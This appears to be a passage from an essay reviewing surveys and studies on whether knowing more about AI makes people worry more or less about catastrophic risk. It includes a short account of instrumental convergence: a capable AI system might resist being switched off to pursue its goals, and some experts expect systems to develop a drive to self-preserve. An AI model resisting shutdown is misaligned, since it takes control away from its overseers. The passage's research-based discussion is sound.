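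*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups from July and August 2026 in which the research firm Engagious compared two ways of making catastrophe seem plausible. Neither involved explaining the technology. In the first round, participants heard that the heads of AI companies had warned of catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In the second round, participants heard about the attack on Hugging Face instead. Most hadn't known about it, many were horrified, and the danger no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

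Engagious gives no figures for this effect. The firm also changed other parts of the script between rounds and didn't assign people to the two versions at random. But the result is consistent with the one for health warnings, where people reacted to what could go wrong without needing much explanation of why.

In the first round, participants supported six proposed rules for AI, including government safety tests and a way to switch off AI systems in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. If that is true of the wider public, a video could make viewers less afraid of losing control of AI and still leave them in favour of regulating it.

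## Whether people who know more about AI worry less

Researchers have mostly relied on surveys to find out whether years of accumulated knowledge about AI go with more or less worry, because the five-minute explanation an experiment can test won't make anyone an expert. Members of the public who score well on AI literacy tests seem to fear AI slightly less, while AI experts who know the arguments about catastrophic risk seem to worry more than experts who don't. Both links are weak, and surveys can't show whether the knowledge changed anyone's mind.

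### Less magic and slightly less fear

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports that people who understand AI less tend to be more willing to use it. Most people expect the opposite. When the researchers asked 36 executives at a European insurance company which customers they would target with AI products, all 36 chose those with high AI literacy.

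The researchers measured AI literacy with two multiple-choice tests. They wrote one themselves, with 25 questions on topics such as where companies use AI, technical concepts and regulation, and Claude and ChatGPT wrote the 17 questions in the other. In a comparison of 27 countries and six other studies, people with lower literacy were generally more willing to use AI. In a representative sample of 1,006 Americans, for example, low scorers were more open to having an AI rather than a person invent a recipe or a funny story. They also agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", and this sense of magic accounted for part of the difference. The pattern reversed for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, such as checking facts for a news outlet.

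This is close to Weizenbaum's remark that a program's magic crumbles once someone explains it, but people who lose their awe of AI can still fear it.

Tully and colleagues measured fear of AI in a study of 1,000 people, mainly to check whether it explained who wanted to use AI. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they feared that AI would make people lose their humanity, turn against humans, make humans obsolete, or make people lose the ability to connect with each other. Those who did better on the 17-question test were less afraid. Fear scores were 0.09 points lower for each extra correct answer, so someone with 15 right answers would on average score about 0.45 points lower than someone with 10.

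That difference is small. The published figures imply a correlation of about −0.11, where 0 would mean no link and −1 a perfect inverse link. Of two participants picked at random, the one with the higher test score would be less fearful about 54 times in 100.

The high scorers in this study were a little less afraid of AI than the low scorers, which fits the claim that learning how models work leads people to dismiss the risk. But they also rated AI as more capable at tasks such as composing a song or flying a plane. That doesn't fit the usual reasoning behind the claim, because people who call AI "just autocomplete" tend to mean that it can't do much.

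The measure of fear also covers much more than AI risk. Only the item about AI turning against humans clearly describes a loss of control, and a person who fears becoming obsolete may be thinking of their job. The knowledge tests cover much more than how a model computes its output, so a high score doesn't mean that someone understands that process.

By contrast, *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Lee and others in which people who knew more about ChatGPT perceived greater risks. People who had used it tended to recognise its benefits. Whether people who know more worry more or less may therefore depend on what researchers count as knowledge and which risks they ask about.

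### Knowing the calculation and knowing the argument

Researchers use "AI literacy" for several kinds of knowledge. Li and colleagues describe a framework that divides it into knowing how the technology works, what effects it has, and how to use it. They note that most tests focus on only one of these. Someone could do well in all three without having encountered the main arguments that AI might escape human control.

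One of those arguments rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals. Suppose one AI system has the goal of filling a hotel and another of curing a disease. Both would do better with more computing power, and neither could finish the job if somebody switched it off. The worry is that a capable enough system might therefore resist being switched off, even though nobody gave it that goal.

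None of this follows from matrix multiplication. A person could understand either softmax or instrumental convergence without having heard of the other. People can also know an argument and reject it, as Bender evidently does.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked AI experts to rate how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 responded. All of them had at least a little knowledge of machine learning algorithms, but 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. The figure was 33% for the alignment problem, which is the question of how to make AI systems reliably pursue human interests.

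Field also asked respondents how far they agreed with nine statements, and their answers tended to fall into two groups. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool thought that future AI systems won't have goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

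The tool view resembles the argument that a text predictor can't be dangerous, which some experts evidently find convincing. One wrote that language models "are non-agential and have no intrinsic motivations or objectives". But many respondents must have mixed the two views. Of the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both.

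Experts who knew the safety terms were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. Experts more familiar with instrumental convergence were also less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Field suggests that sceptical experts may be unfamiliar with the research rather than opposed to its premises.

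A handful of people could account for much of that correlation. About 9% of the respondents were AI safety researchers, which is at most ten people, and most of them came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. On average, they rated their agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated at 1.57 out of 5, compared with 3.27 among academics. They also knew the safety terms far better than the others. If they rated their familiarity with instrumental convergence two points higher than everyone else on a 0-to-4 scale, that alone would produce a correlation of roughly −0.15 to −0.2, even if familiarity made no difference among the other experts.

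It is also unclear whether the knowledge or the worry came first. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety and learn its vocabulary than people who think the worry is silly.

Field tried to test the effect of the arguments directly by randomly assigning respondents one of four short readings. Three warned about advanced technology, including an excerpt by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention catastrophe. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but Field found no statistically significant effect. Even very different readings produced similar responses.

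The test was too small to show that experts' views are hard to shift, which is how Field interprets the result. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each reading. With groups of that size, researchers can reliably detect only differences of about one point or more on the 5-point scale. A five-minute reading is unlikely to move a professional's opinion that far.

The Harvard audience that heard Soares speak also complicates Field's explanation. Kestin and Soares report that before the talk, attendees who knew the arguments well gave about the same estimates of the likelihood of catastrophe as those who had barely heard of them. If knowing the arguments reliably made people more worried, the first group should have given higher estimates. But newcomers who choose to attend a talk about human extinction are probably more anxious about AI than most people who don't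 know the arguments.

### How the question changes the answer

AI researchers can look either alarmed or unconcerned, depending on the survey. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 survey of 4,260 AI researchers, mostly at universities. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 who answered it, 3.4% wrote about existential risk and another 4.0% about keeping AI aligned with human values or under control. More named malicious use, misinformation or jobs.

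A year earlier, the research group AI Impacts had asked researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The survey used several versions of the question, and *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers, depending on the version, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

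These results are compatible. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 10% and still name misinformation as the biggest worry because it is already happening. Asking people for their biggest worry shows what they prioritize, but they can estimate the probability of a risk they never otherwise think about.

| Who answered | What the survey asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | The chance that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
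| AI researchers, 2024 | The one thing that worries them most about AI | 3.4% named existential risk |
| Field's AI experts | Whether technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% agreed |
| Field's AI experts | Whether catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% agreed |

O'Donovan and colleagues object to the probability question because it treats researchers as if they could predict the future, and because the organisation asking it focuses on existential risk. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, says in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that she ignored her invitation to the survey, and speculates that people keen to be heard are more likely to reply. Her concern is fair, but it also applies to the other surveys, since O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 7.6% and Field's was about 10%.

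Some researchers' answers to the open-ended question sound dismissive of AI risk. One was most worried by "The inability of people to recognize that current AI is not intelligent". Another wrote, "Nothing, it's just a software." But in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who did most of the sorting, lists only 1.4% of answers as expressing no worry. Knowing how the technology works evidently doesn't stop researchers from worrying about what people will do with it.

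The survey also bears on the opacity claim. Another 3.8% of researchers were most worried about AI being a black box, slightly more than the share who named existential risk. On average, though, researchers cared less than the British public about AI systems being able to explain their decisions, even though researchers have the most reason to know that nobody can explain a model's parameters. But the question was about trading accuracy against explanation in everyday decisions, and researchers might answer differently about a system that could escape control.

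Researchers' opinions may have changed since 2024. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a November survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. This figure isn't comparable with the earlier 3%, since a person can support a slowdown because of jobs or misinformation.

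### Experts and the public

Experts are generally more hopeful about AI than the public is. *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which 1,110 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts judged scenarios drawn from a list of 71. The experts were more optimistic and gave more weight to benefits than to hazards. Pew Research Center compared 5,410 American adults, surveyed in August 2024, with 1,013 AI experts. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, as did 17% of the public.

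The experts' greater hope doesn't seem to come from thinking AI is weak. *A 50-Point Gap*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports on a forecasting panel in which experts predicted much faster AI progress than the public did. Tully and colleagues similarly found that high scorers thought AI was more capable.

None of these comparisons is mainly about catastrophe. Polls that ask the public about it directly find widespread worry. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. In another September poll, reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. A researcher who puts the chance at 5% might well also say they are concerned, so comparing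 these figures with the researchers' median would exaggerate the difference between the two groups.

The results can also depend on which experts are surveyed. University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) describes a survey of 272 specialists in AI risk, which found that respondents considered AI a severe threat to national security and the financial sector. People who study AI's dangers for a living will probably rate them higher than people who build image classifiers.

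### Other differences between the people who know more and those who know less

People who know a lot about AI differ from other people in many ways, and any of these differences could explain why they worry more or less. For example, they tend to know more about other subjects. Tully and colleagues gave 401 people the AI test and a test of history, biology, geography and literature, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.51.

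If knowing about AI had no effect on fear, but general knowledge had a correlation of −0.22 with fear, the AI test would still appear to predict fear, with a correlation of 0.51 × −0.22, or about −0.11. That is as large as the link Tully and colleagues found. Their data can't be used to test this explanation, because they didn't give the general knowledge test to the people whose fear they measured. They did check that general knowledge couldn't explain who used AI more.

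Formal education might have the same effect. In 2023, 70% of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of the 273 Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey cited by Kestin and Soares. Harvard students are also younger than most voters and differ from them in many other ways, so this comparison is only weak evidence.

Gender probably explains a little of the link. Men did better on the AI test (a correlation of 0.21), and 2026 research by King's College London found that men in Britain were among the groups most excited about AI's benefits. Among the AI experts Pew surveyed, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to be good for the country. But to explain the whole link, being male would need a correlation of about −0.5 with fear, which would be a very large difference between men and women.

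Experts may also have money or a career at stake. In Pew's survey, 76% of AI experts expected the technology to benefit them personally. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers at companies were more likely than others to say the public worries too much about AI. Yet Karanam reports that the share who named existential risk as their main worry was about the same in industry and academia, which is hard to explain if researchers' fears depend on money. Safety researchers have an interest too, because their jobs depend on other people taking the risk seriously. People who expect AI to end in disaster may also decide not to build it, which would leave the companies with more optimistic staff even if nobody changed their mind for money.

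Prior beliefs about where AI is heading make a clearer difference. About half of the AI researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues thought that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most tasks, is inevitable. Of these, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Those who disagreed were more often worried about hype (10% compared with 2%). Both groups presumably know how a neural network works, so differences in that knowledge are unlikely to explain much of this.

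### Whether using AI matters more than understanding it

Piper, who objects to calling assistants next-word predictors, thinks experience using AI matters more than theory. She writes in The Argument that, in her experience, how seriously people take AI depends mostly on whether their daily work has required, or at least allowed, them to use it. Most socialists she knows of dismiss AI as hype, except those who work in data analysis. She says journalists and sociologists are mostly scornful, while programmers and economists have watched AI do things they knew were hard.

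She offers no data, and one of her readers had the opposite impression. The reader thought writers were the people most easily awed by language models, and found Claude little help with a large programming project because its mistakes took so long to track down. So using AI for work can also leave people less impressed.

The available data don't settle the question. In the ChatGPT research that Li and colleagues cite, users were more aware of the benefits, which partly fits Piper's view. But Tully and colleagues found that people who had used AI tools more often in the previous six months tended to know less about AI. Researchers who treat regular users as well informed could therefore mistake the effects of using AI for the effects of understanding it.

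In Field's survey, people working in industry were slightly more likely than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated (3.57 against 3.27 out of 5). Engineers probably use AI at work more than most people, so this is weak evidence against the idea that hands-on experience makes people worry. But fewer than 20 respondents worked in industry, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

By taking AI seriously, Piper means believing that it can do important things. Someone might become convinced of that through experience without learning whether AI is dangerous.

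The kind of AI people use probably matters too. Tully and colleagues, who submitted their paper in May 2024, asked about tools such as ChatGPT and image generators. Piper was describing an agent that installed software on her computer and edited a video game while she did her own work. Most chatbot users in 2024 hadn't watched an agent work around an obstacle, and an explanation of softmax wouldn't show them that. To test Piper's suggestion, researchers could give such an agent to a randomly chosen half of a group of office workers for a few weeks, then ask everyone what AI can do and how likely a catastrophe is.
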